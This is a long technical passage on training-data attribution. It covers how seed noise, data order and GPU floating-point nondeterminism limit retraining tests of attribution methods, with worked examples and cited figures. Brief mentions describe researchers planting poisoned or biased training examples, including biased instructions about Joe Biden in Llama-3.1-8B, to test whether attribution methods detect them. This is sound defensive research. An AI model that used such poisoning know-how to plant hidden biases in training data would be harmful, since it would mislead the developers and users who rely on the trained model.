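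Lowering the learning rate reduces the error at each step, but a developer can't do this for a model that has already finished training. It also helps less if the new model needs more steps to learn the same amount. In the toy example, cutting the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01 and training for 1,000 steps instead of 100 gives almost the same result. The models still end at 1 and −1, and the derivative still predicts no difference. Schioppa and colleagues' bound on how far two runs can separate depends on the sum of the learning rates, so halving the rate and doubling the steps leaves it unchanged.

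Deng and colleagues kept the number of steps fixed in their MNIST experiments, so their models with low learning rates also trained less. Adam moves each parameter by roughly the learning rate at each step, so 78 steps at 10⁻⁶ move it by less than about 0.0001 in total. The correlation of 0.948 at that rate therefore comes from a network that training had hardly changed.

Kwok and colleagues made their classifier more stable by raising the learning rate more slowly at the start, using larger batches, or making the network wider and shallower. Combining the slower learning rate increase with the wider network helped more than either did alone, but did not eliminate the early instability.

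For the language models, Lee and colleagues tried the small constant that MAGIC adds under Adam's square root. Without it, the scores in a short window were not finite, but with a value of 10⁻⁶, the LDS was 0.96. In a full run, values of 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻² stopped the 86M model from learning to solve any of the test problems. No value they tried both preserved this ability and gave stable scores for the whole run.

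Attribution does not start failing at a fixed number of steps. For the ResNet-9 classifier in the previous section, the exact derivative still predicted the effects of small removals well in a run of 2,000 steps. But that training setup was smooth, and a developer would need retraining tests to know whether the derivative predicts as well for another model.

Retraining can also directly measure the effect of removing a whole category of data. Lee and colleagues started from the point where the 152M model first solved some test problems, removed one arithmetic format at a time and trained for eight epochs, with three seeds for each. The model solved an average of 148 problems after a random removal of the same size, 126 without the single facts, and none without the worked examples, which were the only data in the same format as the test.

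The window scores would not have predicted this collapse. Worked examples were overrepresented among both the most helpful and the most harmful 5% of blocks, and their average score was close to zero. Ranking the four formats by their share of the most helpful blocks did give the same order as ranking them by the damage from removing them, but a random order would match 1 time in 24.

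## Random initialization and data order: an effect hidden by variation between runs

Retraining reveals the effect of removing data only if that effect is large compared with the variation between runs. Removing all the worked examples from the arithmetic data left the model unable to solve any test problem, an effect easily large enough to detect. The effect of removing one example among thousands is usually too small to detect, because a different random seed can change the output much more.

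### Two parts of a prediction's error

Ilyas and Engstrom split the average squared error of an attribution method's prediction into two parts. Let p be the predicted output for a given set of training data, and f the output of a model trained on that set, which varies with the seed. Then

average of (p − f)² = (p − average of f)² + variance of f.

The first part is the reducible error, which a better method could bring to zero. The variance of f stays the same whatever the method predicts.

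The toy model starts at 0 and moves halfway toward each example. If the data are 10 and 2 in random order, it ends at 3.5 or 5.5, so its average is 4.5 and its variance is 1. A prediction of 5 is off by 1.5 or 0.5, which gives an average squared error of 1.25, of which 0.25 is reducible. A prediction of 4.5 has the lowest possible average squared error but is still off by 1 in every run.

Researchers estimating the average output of a training recipe can treat variance between runs as measurement error and average over more runs. The variance still affects any prediction of how the next model will turn out, because the data do not determine the seed. Fixing the seed eliminates the variance, apart from hardware noise.

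Removing data can also change how much the results vary between runs. Without the 10, the toy model ends at 1 in every run, so removing the 10 lowers the average by 3.5 and eliminates the variation. As *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* notes, some recent work therefore includes the randomness of training in what attribution should describe.

### How many runs one removal needs

Suppose removing an example shifts the average output by 0.001, and the outputs of otherwise identical runs have a standard deviation of 0.05. With n runs on the full data and n runs without the example, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 0.05 × √(2/n). For the shift to equal two standard errors,

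n = 2 × (2 × 0.05 / 0.001)² = 20,000.

That is 40,000 training runs for a single example, and the experiment would still miss the shift about half the time, because chance can make the measured difference smaller than the true one. Detecting the shift 80% of the time takes about 39,000 runs per group, or 78,000 in total.

The required number of runs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect. If 100 examples each shift the output by 0.001 in the same direction, removing all of them shifts it by 0.1, and the same formula gives two runs per group. Using the same seeds in both groups also helps if runs with the same seed stay similar after the removal. For an effect of 0.001, a correlation of 0.9 between paired outputs would cut the number from 20,000 to 2,000. But Kwok and colleagues found that changing a single weight at the start of training can send a network to a different solution,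 so the paired outputs may be only weakly correlated.

Real networks trained with the same recipe can vary a great deal on a single query. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, reports that 36.2% of 60,000 such networks correctly classified one CIFAR-10 test image. If removing a training example changed that share by one percentage point, measuring the change at two standard errors would take about 18,500 runs with the example and as many without it.

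### Retraining results that change with the seed

Early evaluations often used a single retraining run per removed example. Karthikeyan and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, tested whether such results are reproducible. They trained a small convolutional network on 1,000 handwritten 0s and 1s from MNIST, then retrained it without each image in turn, starting from the same initial parameters. They repeated the experiment with other seeds and measured how well the effects correlated between seeds, and did the same for the scores of several attribution methods.

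| Effect or score | Correlation between initializations | Correlation between data orders |
|---|---|---|
| Measured by leave-one-out retraining | 0.043 | 0.112 |
| Influence function | 0.023 | 0.071 |
| TracIn | 0.782 | 0.849 |
| Gradient similarity, equal lengths | 0.955 | 0.976 |

The retraining results for one seed barely correlated with those for another. On a dataset of handwritten letters, the correlations were lower still, at 0.008 and 0.004. A method that perfectly matched the results for one seed would therefore barely correlate with the results for another.

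Stable scores are not necessarily accurate. Gradient similarity scores hardly changed between seeds, but Karthikeyan and Søgaard found that the most stable methods were the worst at detecting deliberately poisoned training examples. They recommend averaging each method's scores over several models, which improved detection.

Nguyen, Seo and Oh argued in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (2023) that users also need to know the spread around that average. They took a Bayesian view, treating a trained network as one draw from a probability distribution, so the effect of removing an example is also random. They estimated the mean and variance of this effect from ten training runs with the example and ten without it, using the last five saved versions of the network from each run. They then used a t-test to compute a p-value, which is high when noise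 alone could easily explain the measured effect.

They did this for every pair of a training image and a test image in two tiny datasets. With random initialization, the average p-value was 0.331 for 150 MNIST training images and 0.692 for 500 CIFAR-10 images. When they fixed the initialization and varied only the batches, the averages fell to 0.025 and 0.487, so initialization caused more of the variation. With only the batches varying on MNIST, the average also rose with model size, from 0.025 for a two-layer network to 0.786 for a much larger vision transformer.

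These p-values are more useful for comparisons than as exact probabilities. If no removal had any effect, a well-calibrated test would give an average of 0.5, so an average of 0.692 suggests that the test overestimated the noise, possibly because it treated runs as independent even when they shared initial parameters.

Nguyen and colleagues found pairs of images with a consistent effect across runs, but such pairs were rare. They advise using attribution only for these pairs, although finding them requires the repeated retraining that attribution is meant to avoid. In their main MNIST comparison, no method's average scores correlated with the average effects measured by retraining. Ten independent runs may have been too few to reveal a correlation, because averages over ten runs can still be mostly noise.

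### Predicting a distribution of outputs

Mlodozeniec and colleagues use far more runs and change the goal of attribution. In distributional attribution, each training run draws one model from a distribution of possible models, and the task is to predict how the distribution of outputs changes when the training data change. An example's influence is the difference between the distributions with and without it, and the user chooses how to measure that difference.

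For the toy model with 10 and 2 in random order, removing the 10 replaces the outputs 3.5 and 5.5 with an output that is always 1. Three measures of the difference are:

- The mean falls by 3.5.
- The variance falls by 1.
- The Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the outputs have to move to turn one distribution into the other, is √((2.5² + 4.5²)/2) ≈ 3.64.

The choice of measure can change which data count as influential. Mlodozeniec and colleagues removed random groups of training data from two small networks, retrained them and ranked the groups by each measure. The top tenth by change in mean shared 47% of its groups with the top tenth by Wasserstein distance for one network and 54% for the other. It shared only 8% and 11% with the top tenth by change in variance, about the overlap expected by chance.

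Even when two examples have the same average effect, the better one to remove can depend on how many models the developer plans to train. *f-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025) compares two harmful examples. Removing the first raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points in every run, while removing the second raises it by 1 point, but only in one run out of ten. A developer who will train one more model can count on an improvement only from removing the first, but one who will train many and keep the best gains more from removing the second.

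Panda and colleagues score an example by how easily a statistical test could distinguish training with it from training without it. To avoid retraining, they replace the results of many runs with gradient similarities from many points in a single run. For Llama-3.1-8B, the scores varied 64% less across three seeds than scores from LESS, a gradient-based selection method. The top fifth of the ranking contained more than 60% of the biased instructions about Joe Biden that the researchers had planted, compared with 44% for LESS. But these tests do not compare the scores with retraining results, and the variation within one run may differ from the variation between runs.

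Mlodozeniec and colleagues instead train models on the full data with many seeds. For each model, they use unrolling to estimate how the removal would shift it, then treat the shifted models as samples from the distribution of models trained without the removed data. The shifted models need to match retrained models only as a distribution, not individually.

One test of this used leave-one-out retraining of a small network that predicts the strength of concrete. The network was trained with 500 seeds on the full dataset and, for each of four examples, retrained with 500 seeds without that example. For individual models, the correlation between predicted and actual outputs was close to zero. When outputs were averaged over seeds first, the correlation rose with the number averaged, approaching 0.9 with hundreds.

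Mlodozeniec and colleagues conclude that leave-one-out tests are noisy but not fundamentally unsuited to attribution. The experiment supports this for a small network and exact unrolling, but it covers only four removals and one query. Four pairs of unrelated numbers would reach a correlation of 0.9 about one time in twenty. Averaging over seeds removes only the noise, so if a formula describes the wrong optimizer or the wrong response, its average will still be wrong.

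### Pruning data with one seed or ten

A second experiment tested whether averaging helps choose better training data. Mlodozeniec and colleagues trained a Swin transformer, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10 and used influence functions to find the 5,000 images whose removal should reduce the validation loss most. In the fixed-seed version, they chose the images for each seed using only the model trained with that seed. In the distributional version, they averaged the scores of ten models and removed the same images for every seed. They then retrained with the original seeds.

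Both versions improved test accuracy over training on all the data, but the distributional version improved it more on average, even though the retraining used the seeds for which the fixed-seed scores had been calculated.

There are two possible explanations. Removing a tenth of the data may change a run so much that the original seed is little help in predicting the outcome. Averaging ten sets of scores also reduces error, which would help even if every seed had its own best set of images to remove. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, so a more accurate fixed-seed method might still have done better.

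### Why unrolling approaches the influence function

Mlodozeniec and colleagues used influence functions for the larger model because exact unrolling takes a lot of compute. Their main theorem gives conditions under which the two methods agree after long training, even if the loss is not convex.

Averaged over random batches, each step of SGD changes the estimated shift d from removing an example z to

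d ← (I − ηH) × d + (η/N) × ∇ℓ(z),

where η is the learning rate, H is the Hessian and N is the number of examples. If the model has settled at a minimum, d stops changing when H × d = ∇ℓ(z)/N. The solution is (1/N) × H⁻¹ × ∇ℓ(z), which is the influence function.

For example, a model that estimates the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10 is at 4. If the curvature is 1 and the learning rate is 0.1, each training step multiplies the shift from removing the 10 by 0.9 and then subtracts 0.15. The shift is −0.98 after 10 steps and −1.49 after 50, close to the influence function's estimate of −1.5.

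The full proof has to allow for random batches and for parameters that are still moving. Its main assumptions are:

- The gradients and curvature are bounded and change smoothly, and the parameters do not grow without limit.
- The learning rate falls toward zero, but slowly enough that the sum of all the learning rates is infinite. The sum of their squares must be finite. A rate proportional to 1/t at step t meets both conditions.
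- Training converges to a local minimum, and quickly enough. If it ends at a saddle point, where the loss curves upward in some directions and downward in others, the estimated shift can grow without limit.
- At the minimum, the curvature in each direction is either zero or clearly above zero, and the removed example has no gradient in the flat directions.

Flat directions need this special condition because nothing there shrinks the shift. If the example kept pushing in a flat direction, the shift would grow forever. If it pushed there only early in training, the shift would remain, but the influence function would omit it. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that this omitted shift had almost no effect on the queries for the concrete-strength data. Late in training, the predictions of unrolling and influence functions correlated at about 0.9, and they agreed more closely at smaller learning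 rates.

The theorem shows that two estimates agree with each other, but both can still differ from the effect of a complete removal. In the earlier model with parameters a and b, for example, both estimates predict that removing the second example after long training has no effect, although retraining from scratch without it lowers a by 1. The theorem's assumptions also exclude many practical runs, such as those that use AdamW or stop long before they converge.

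### How noise and small samples distort the LDS

Variation between runs also affects the linear datamodeling score (LDS). Let the signal be the differences in average output between the random subsets of training data, and the noise the differences between seeds on the same subset. If λ is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the signal, and R is the number of runs per subset, Vary and colleagues give the measured correlation as

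true correlation / √(1 + λ/R).

This formula gives the linear correlation, but noise lowers the rank correlation in much the same way. If the standard deviation of the noise is three times that of the signal, λ is 9. Even a perfect method then has a correlation of only 0.32 with single retraining runs, and 0.60 with the average of five runs per subset.

Vary and colleagues estimated λ for three models, each trained on random halves of its data. BERT's task, QNLI, was to judge whether a sentence answers a question. The table shows the highest correlation a perfect method could reach at the median λ.

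| Model and data | λ | 1 run per subset | 5 runs | 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| BERT, QNLI | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The noise is probably lower for GPT-2 and BERT because every fine-tuning run of each model started from the same pretrained parameters, while ResNet-9 started from random ones.

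Noise between runs hides the effect of smaller removals much more. If the effects of individual examples add up, dropping a random 1% of the data produces about 1/25 of the signal variance that dropping half does. With the same noise, λ for ResNet-9 would rise from 3.43 to about 87, and even a perfect method's predictions would have a correlation of only 0.11 with the results of single runs. MAGIC's near-perfect scores for 1% removals are therefore possible only because its tests fix the seed.

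Vary and colleagues correct for the noise by training at least two models per subset. Suppose the signal variance is 1 and the noise variance is 9. The averages of two runs then have a variance of 1 + 9/2 = 5.5, and a perfect method has a correlation of 0.43 with them. The differences between runs on the same subset give the noise variance, 9. Subtracting half of that, 4.5, from 5.5 leaves the signal variance, 1. Using 1 instead of 5.5 to compute the correlation raises it from 0.43 to 1.

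The correction makes better use of a fixed number of runs than averaging. Averaging more runs per subset reduces the noise but leaves fewer subsets. According to the paper's error bounds, halving the error takes about eight times as many runs with averaging and four times as many with the correction. In the experiments, the correction needed only two runs per subset to estimate the usual five-run LDS, and it reached the same accuracy with between a fifth and half as many runs in total. On CIFAR-10, averaging 20 runs per subset still left more bias than the correction did with two.

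Having too few subsets causes a separate bias. With m subsets, the expected value of the measured rank correlation is

[(m − 2) × ρ + 3 × τ] / (m + 1),

where ρ is the true rank correlation and τ is Kendall's tau, which is usually closer to zero. If ρ is 0.6 and the data follow a normal distribution, τ is about 0.42. The measured value is then 0.55 on average with 10 subsets and 0.58 with 32. Averaging over thousands of queries does not help, because every query has a bias of this kind.

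Both correlations can be measured, so the formula can also be solved for ρ. On CIFAR-10, this estimated the average LDS over 2,000 queries with a typical error of 3.2%, using only four subsets. Four subsets would give very little information about any single query. Each subset also had 40 retrained models, so the estimate still took many training runs.

Attribution scores also depend on the seed of the model that produces them, so averaging over several models often raises the LDS. Vary and colleagues used a similar formula to predict the LDS of larger groups of models from two models, or from five for TRAK on CIFAR-10. Their predictions were within 0.008 of the measured values.

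A corrected LDS measures how well a method predicts average outputs, so it can overstate how well the method predicts the next run. On CIFAR-10, a method with a corrected correlation of 0.9 would have a correlation of only about 0.43 with single retraining runs. The lower figure is the relevant one for someone who plans to train one new model.

### Fixing the seed or averaging over seeds

The two responses to seed noise answer different questions:

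| User's question | Quantity to estimate | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Did this example cause the error in this model? | Effect with the original seed and data order | Repeat the run with the example's weight set to zero |
| Would a new model do better without these examples? | Average effect over seeds | Compare the averages of many runs with and without them |
| Would new models be more consistent without them? | Change in the variance | Compare the spread of the same runs |

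Ilyas and Engstrom point out that a perfect fixed-seed method could also give the average effect, because a user could apply it to many seeds and average the results. But a user can't work out the effects for individual seeds from their average. In the toy model, the average effect of −3.5 is not enough to determine the separate effects of −2.5 and −4.5 in the two data orders.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues prefer the distributional question because current methods can answer it more accurately. Even with a fixed seed, removing data can lead training to a different solution. Smoother training avoids much of this problem, so the better approach depends partly on whether the developer can still choose how to train the model.

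A fixed-seed effect can also be real without revealing much about the example. Suppose training ends at 1 or −1 with equal probability, and deleting any one early example sends half of all runs to the other value. If deleting an example changes one run's result from 1 to −1, its effect on that model is −2, but its effect on the distribution is zero because new runs would still end at each value half the time. Deleting any one of many other examples would have changed that run in the same way. Someone investigating a single model should therefore also rerun training with the same seed but without a few randomly chosen examples, to see whether the suspected example stands out.

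Scores from one seed can be a poor guide for choosing the next model's training data. Lee and colleagues found almost no correlation between the rankings of individual text blocks across seeds, although the same data formats stood out each time. A developer who can train a large model only once can't measure this variation for that model. Training smaller models with several seeds can show whether a ranking is stable at that scale, but Nguyen and colleagues' results suggest that the noise may grow with model size.

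## Identical runs with different results: floating-point arithmetic and GPUs

Training runs with the same seed and data order can still produce different results because of rounding and the varying order of operations on graphics processors (GPUs). This hardware noise also affects the retrained models that researchers use to check attribution scores.

### Why the order of addition matters

Computers store most values in training as floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits. The 32-bit format keeps 24 binary digits. Around 100,000,000, the numbers it can represent are 8 apart, so 100,000,001 rounds to 100,000,000. The order of a sum can therefore change its result:

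(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

Training consists largely of long sums. Each matrix multiplication adds up many products, and each batch gradient adds up the contributions of many examples. The rounding differences are usually much smaller than in this example, but they can arise at every step.

One cause is that a GPU splits a long sum among many processing units. In the fastest versions of some operations, each unit adds its part to the total as soon as it finishes, and the finishing order varies. In *DASH*, Qiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in attention, the operation that lets a language model combine information from different words. They computed the same gradients ten times, and the largest deviation averaged 0.00049. When they made the units add their parts in a fixed order, the deviation was zero.

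*CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes two more causes. First, a software library may contain several versions of the same operation and choose between them by timing each one, so a small change in timing can lead it to pick a version that adds numbers in a different order. Second, when several GPUs share the work, they must combine their partial sums, and NVIDIA's communication library chooses how to do this based on the message size, the number of GPUs and the network layout.

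Different chips can produce different results even when they add numbers in the same order. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open-1B* that some hardware rounds once when calculating a × b + c, while other hardware rounds twice. Apple's GPUs replace numbers extremely close to zero with zero, while NVIDIA's keep them by default. The same random seed also produces different random numbers on different platforms.

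Rhyner and colleagues measured the combined effect by training an 8-billion-parameter language model for 200 steps on an AMD chip and an NVIDIA chip, using a 4-bit number format and each chip's standard software. Both runs started from the same state and used the same batches, but their losses differed from the first step onward. On web text, the median difference was 0.75% and the largest was 13.34%.

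### Runs with the same code, seed and data

Two early studies compared hardware noise with seed noise. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, trained a ResNet-14 image classifier on CIFAR-10, with 100 runs for each source of variation. For hardware noise, they fixed every seed and let cuDNN, NVIDIA's library of neural-network operations, run in its usual nondeterministic mode. Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Randomness In Neural Network Training*, studied noise from hardware and software across several chips and networks. The table includes their results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

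| Model | What varied between runs | Standard deviation of accuracy (percentage points) | Test images on which two runs disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-14 | Initial parameters | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| | Hardware noise | 0.22 | 10.5% |
| | All sources | 0.26 | 10.7% |
| ResNet-50 | Everything the seed controls | 0.10 | 14.89% |
| | Hardware noise | 0.05 | 14.68% |

Individual predictions varied between runs even though accuracy barely changed. Two ResNet-50 runs that differed only through hardware noise disagreed on about one image in seven, almost as many as two runs with different seeds. Attribution usually concerns a single output, which can vary between runs even when accuracy is stable.

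The noise from a single operation is tiny, changing the output by 0.003% in one test by Summers and Dinneen. But training can greatly enlarge small differences. The same researchers trained a network deterministically, then trained it again after changing one weight by the smallest amount a 32-bit number allows. The two networks' accuracies differed by 0.18 percentage points after one epoch and 10.42 after three. The gap had shrunk to about 0.1 points by the end of training, but when they repeated the experiment with other weights, the final models varied roughly as much as models trained with different seeds.

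This explains why the effects of separate sources of variation do not add together. Once any small difference has made two runs diverge, further differences add little variation. Zhuang and colleagues found that eliminating only one source does not make the results much more stable. A researcher who fixes the seed but leaves nondeterministic operations switched on may therefore remove very little of the variation.

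Hardware noise can be avoided. Zhuang and colleagues found none on Google's TPUs, which are designed to carry out operations in a fixed order. In the experiments reported in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, fixing all the seeds was enough to produce the same network every time.

### What exact repetition costs

Making a GPU run repeatable usually takes more than setting a random seed. AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility* treats seeded runs as a separate goal from bitwise-deterministic runs, which match in every binary digit. vLLM's *Reproducibility* gives instructions for fixing the communication algorithm and forbidding nondeterministic operations.

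These restrictions can slow training because the GPU has fewer algorithms to choose from, and its processing units may have to wait their turn to add to a sum. Summers and Dinneen put the slowdown at about 15%. Zhuang and colleagues found that deterministic settings added between 1% and 111% to the GPU time for ten common image networks on three kinds of GPU. The largest slowdown was for a test network with large filters on an older chip, which took about 7.5 times as long with deterministic settings.

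Some of these slowdowns have since shrunk. Qiang and colleagues found that fixing the order of addition could slow attention's gradient calculation by up to 37.9%. They made the deterministic version up to 1.28 times as fast as before by rearranging the work so that fewer units had to wait.

The overhead also depends on what the user wants to change without affecting the result. Guaranteeing exact repetition on the same machines adds the least overhead, and Rhyner and colleagues list a reported figure of only 2% for NVIDIA's Megatron Core training software. Their own system, CertiSum, gives identical results on different numbers of GPUs and on both AMD and NVIDIA chips. Donaghy and colleagues went further with Open-1B, a language model with 1.6 billion parameters. Anyone can replay a step of its training on an ordinary processor, an NVIDIA GPU or an Apple computer and check that every digit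 matches.

| System | What can change without altering the result | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Megatron Core | Nothing | 2% more time |
| CertiSum | Number of GPUs, AMD or NVIDIA chips | 12% to 61% more time on larger inputs |
| Open-1B | Number of GPUs, type of processor | 5.2 to 6.8 times as long |

The overheads are only roughly comparable because CertiSum's is measured against the same 4-bit training without exact sums, while Open-1B's is measured against a well-optimized 16-bit version of the same model.

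### Noise in the retrained model

Suppose leaving out an example raises the loss on a query by 0.002, while hardware noise gives that loss a standard deviation of 0.005 across identical runs. The difference between one run with the example and one without it then has a standard deviation of 0.005 × √2 ≈ 0.007, more than three times the effect.

No scoring formula can predict this part of the difference. A formula can use the data, the settings and the recorded parameters, but runs in which all of these are identical still produce different models. Recording the order in which the GPU's units finished would not help, because the order will be different in the next run.

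Evaluations usually measure each removal's effect by subtracting the same recorded loss from the retrained model's loss. Noise in the recorded run therefore shifts all the measured effects by the same amount, which can change their signs but not their order. Noise in the retrained models differs from one removal to the next, so it can change the order too.

Hardware noise limits a perfect method's correlation with single retraining runs in the same way that seed noise does. The limit is 1/√(1 + λ), where λ is now the variance of the hardware noise divided by the variance of the true effects. It is 0.89 if the noise has half the standard deviation of the effects and 0.71 if the two standard deviations are equal.

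### How small the noise was in one attribution study

Deng and colleagues report that hardware noise was small compared with the total error of their attribution scores. Their breakdown of the error is not enough on its own to show this, because it does not separate hardware noise from other errors.

Their correlations at least set an upper limit on the noise. If a method's scores have a correlation of r with the measured effects, λ cannot be much more than 1/r² − 1, because more noise would have kept the correlation below r. The limit is approximate because they used rank correlations and a limited number of examples.

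| Model and learning rate | Correlation for AdamW-influence | Largest λ consistent with it |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, 10⁻⁵ | 0.786 | 0.62 |
| GPT-2, 10⁻⁵ | 0.842 | 0.41 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.276 | 12 |

In the perceptron and GPT-2 runs, the hardware noise therefore probably had less variance than the true effects, but it was not necessarily small. The Llama result does not support the same conclusion, because a correlation of 0.276 could come from a poor estimate, a noisy reference or both. All of these runs were short, which gave small differences little time to grow.

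Comparing the noise with the total error can also be misleading. At high learning rates, the scores were so inaccurate that even substantial noise would have made up a small share of the error. As attribution methods improve, the same amount of noise will make up a larger share.

The direct way to measure hardware noise is to repeat the original run several times, without removing any data, and see how much the query's loss varies. This variation shows how large the effect of removing data must be for a single retraining run to reveal it. If the loss is identical every time, the noise is zero on that system.

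The noise can be negligible in other settings. MAGIC's exact derivative reached an LDS of 0.995 on a fine-tuned language model with 1% of the data removed. By the same calculation, the noise variance was at most about 1% of the variance between subsets. Removing one example would have a much smaller effect, so the same noise could matter more.

### Changing the training system or the attribution method

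An engineer can eliminate hardware noise by making the training system deterministic before the original run. Doing so afterward does not recreate a model that came from a nondeterministic run. A developer could still train two new models deterministically, one with the example and one without it. The difference between them would be a real effect of removing the example, but on the new model rather than the one already in use.

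The designer of an attribution method can only choose a different quantity to estimate, such as the average effect of removing data over many noisy runs. As with seed noise, that average does not predict the result of a particular rerun.

Some attribution methods benefit from determinism. MAGIC, for example, reruns parts of training to recover earlier states. Hardware noise can make these states differ slightly from the originals, so the derivative MAGIC computes no longer exactly describes the run that produced the model.

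A deterministic system can also stop giving identical results when the model is retrained on different hardware. Rhyner and colleagues trained a model for 40 steps on one GPU and then continued on four. With ordinary 4-bit arithmetic, the loss differed from that of an uninterrupted one-GPU run at the next step. As they kept changing the number of GPUs and how the GPUs shared the work, the gap reached 4.2% on web text. The change in layout caused the gap, since stopping and restarting on one GPU made no difference. Researchers who train a model on a large cluster and retrain it on a smaller one would face the same problem unless their system, like CertiSum, gives the same result on both.

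Comparing two runs bit by bit can reveal such problems early. *OpGuard*, by Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, uses this kind of comparison to find bugs in large language model training. For attribution, a developer could replay part of the original run with no data removed before doing any retraining. If the parameters don't match the recorded ones exactly, the later measurements will contain noise.

### When a removal changes the order of operations

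Deterministic software gives the same output for the same input, but deleting an example changes the input. If the batch becomes smaller, the software may group its sums differently.

Deleting an example that contributes 0 to a sum can change the total, even in a deterministic program, because the remaining numbers may be paired differently. For example, a program might add a batch's contributions in pairs, with four examples contributing 0, 100,000,000, −100,000,000 and 1. In 32-bit arithmetic, the first pair adds up to 100,000,000 and the second rounds to −100,000,000, so the total is 0. If we delete the first example, the first pair becomes 100,000,000 and −100,000,000, which cancel, and adding the 1 gives a total of 1. Each total would be the same every time the program ran on the same examples.

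Setting the example's weight to zero avoids this, because a zero takes the example's place and the other numbers keep theirs. It also keeps the batch the same size, so a change in batch size can't cause the software to choose a different algorithm. Qiang and colleagues state that their form of determinism assumes a fixed batch configuration.

The effect of batch size is easy to observe when a trained model generates text. *CertiSum* reports a test in which a deterministic 16-bit model answered 32 general-knowledge questions and gave the same answers on every run with the same setup. Processing the questions four at a time instead of one at a time changed 3 of the 32 answers. Splitting each batch of four across four GPUs changed 7. The test did not involve training, but training uses many of the same operations.

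Engineers can also make each result independent of batch size. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes Thinking Machines Lab's operations for doing this. The AI company had found that changing batch sizes were the main reason language models gave varying answers with random sampling switched off. Its new operations gave identical outputs in 1,000 repeated runs. They initially added about 61.5% overhead, which another team later reduced to about 34%. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) reports that the system that trained DeepSeek-V4, a large language model from China, is deterministic and independent of batch size.

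CertiSum instead adds without rounding, so the order of addition doesn't affect the result. Its 4-bit numbers are small integers multiplied by a power of two, so their products are whole multiples of a common unit. If the absolute values of all the products in a sum add up to less than 2²⁴ units, every partial sum fits into the 24 binary digits of a 32-bit floating-point number and needs no rounding. The system checks an upper bound on that total and uses slower, exact arithmetic where the check fails or rarely succeeds. On web text, 24 digits were enough for 99.2% of the matrix results.

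Even with exact sums, deleting a document is not equivalent to giving it zero weight. In the 4-bit format, 32 neighboring numbers share one power of two, which determines how each is rounded. When CertiSum calculates weight gradients, each group covers consecutive positions in the batch's text. Deleting a document would usually shift later words into different groups, so their values could be rounded differently before they are added. Open-1B has a similar limitation because its training data are one long stream cut into windows of 4,097 tokens, and deleting a document changes the later windows too.

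Determinism and zero-weighting make the measured effect repeatable, but part of it may still have little to do with the example's content. Summers and Dinneen's networks varied after a one-bit change even though every run was deterministic. Removing an example also changes the rounding in later steps, and an unstable run can amplify those changes into a large difference in the query's loss. A developer can test for this by repeating the original run with one initial weight changed by one bit. If this changes the query's loss about as much as removing the example did, the measured effect is weak evidence that the example itself mattered.
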